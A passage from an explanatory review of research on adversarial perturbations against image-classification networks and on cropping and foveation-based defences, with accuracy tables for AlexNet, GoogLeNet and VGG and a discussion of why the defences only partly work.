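Cumulative histograms showed that the crop changed the perturbation's effect more than the clean image's score. This supports Hypothesis 2, but the test doesn't depend on linearity. For any network, the perturbed image's score after cropping equals f(T(x)) plus the remaining effect of the perturbation, f(T(x + e)) − f(T(x)). Only writing that effect as w · T(e) requires linearity.

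The formula also uses the same w before and after the crop, although the weights differ between images. Cropping may work partly because it changes both the perturbation and the weights the perturbation was made to match.

The table gives top-5 accuracies before and after cropping to the annotated box around the object. In the third column, each photograph has its own minimum perturbation. In the fourth, every perturbation has a norm of 5.3, as in the earlier accuracy tests.

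| Network | Perturbation | Minimum: before, after | Norm of 5.3: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | BFGS | 0.5%, 78.0% | 11.7%, 54.0% |
| AlexNet | Sign | 0.0%, 72.1% | 8.6%, 52.3% |
| GoogLeNet | BFGS | 1.0%, 83.1% | 16.2%, 59.7% |
| GoogLeNet | Sign | 0.1%, 72.9% | 17.9%, 61.3% |
| VGG | BFGS | 0.6%, 82.6% | 14.8%, 51.8% |
| VGG | Sign | 0.1%, 68.6% | 12.4%, 48.7% |

AlexNet's almost complete recovery with BFGS is less impressive than it looks. A minimum perturbation is an easy test for any defence because it is only just large enough to cause an error. Suppose the true class leads by 10 and the perturbation reduces that lead to zero. If cropping removes a tenth of the perturbation's effect, the lead is 1 and the classifier is correct again.

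The results at a norm of 5.3 are more informative. AlexNet's accuracy on perturbed photographs was 54.0% after cropping, compared with 81.9% on cropped photographs without a perturbation. So cropping recovered more than half of the lost accuracy, but the perturbation still caused many errors.

Cropping also removes clutter, which makes objects easier to recognise. Luo and colleagues tested whether this could explain the recovery. They cropped the photographs first, computed new minimum BFGS perturbations for the crops, and then shifted each crop slightly, so that it lost part of the object and took in some background. AlexNet's accuracy rose from 1.8% to 76.8%, although there was almost no clutter left to remove. When the perturbations had a norm of 5.3, the same shift raised accuracy only from 10.4% to 33.0%.

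The object crop needs a hand-drawn box, which a classifier in use wouldn't have, so Luo and colleagues also tried three crops chosen by a program that predicts where people look. With these crops, AlexNet reached 70.8% with the minimum BFGS perturbation and 49.9% at a norm of 5.3.

They also measured how much they had to enlarge the original perturbation for it to cause an error again after a crop or shift. According to the paper's text, the norm had to increase by a factor of about 5 for BFGS and 5 to 8 for Sign, but its table gives factors of 8.4 to 25.9 for BFGS and 3.0 to 6.3 for Sign, depending on the network and the type of crop. If the scores are linear and the crop doesn't change the true class's lead, a factor of 5 means that 20% of the perturbation's effect survived, and a factor of 25 means that 4% did.

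These factors describe the effect of applying a perturbation computed for the whole photograph to a crop of it. They don't mean that the crop is harder to attack. When Luo and colleagues computed a BFGS perturbation for the crop itself, AlexNet's accuracy at a norm of 5.3 was 10.4%, slightly below the 11.7% for whole photographs. They acknowledged that every crop has its own adversarial perturbations, and suggested using a different crop from the one the attacker expects.

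That defence fails if the same perturbation works for many crops. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (Vuyyuru, Banburski and colleagues, 2020) reports that researchers had already made adversarial examples that fooled networks across a wide range of views, angles and lighting, so changing the view was no longer a dependable defence.

Later researchers have built properties of the eye into the network or its training. In *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, Shah, Kashaf and Raj (2023) trained networks on images that became blurrier and less colourful farther from the point where an eye would be looking. These networks' accuracy on perturbed images was up to 25% higher than that of networks trained on ordinary images.

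Vuyyuru and colleagues, including Poggio, a co-author of the 2015 paper, averaged a network's scores over five fixation points. One version sampled the image densely near each point and sparsely farther away, as the retina does. Another combined crops of several sizes around each point. Their attacks calculated gradients through the whole process, which avoids the main weakness of the first retina-filter test. However, most of the attacks used only five PGD steps, and most of the experiments used only ten ImageNet classes. The two versions improved robustness by about 0% to 30% for perturbations of up to 0.02, or about 5 brightness levels, but made no significant difference for larger ones.
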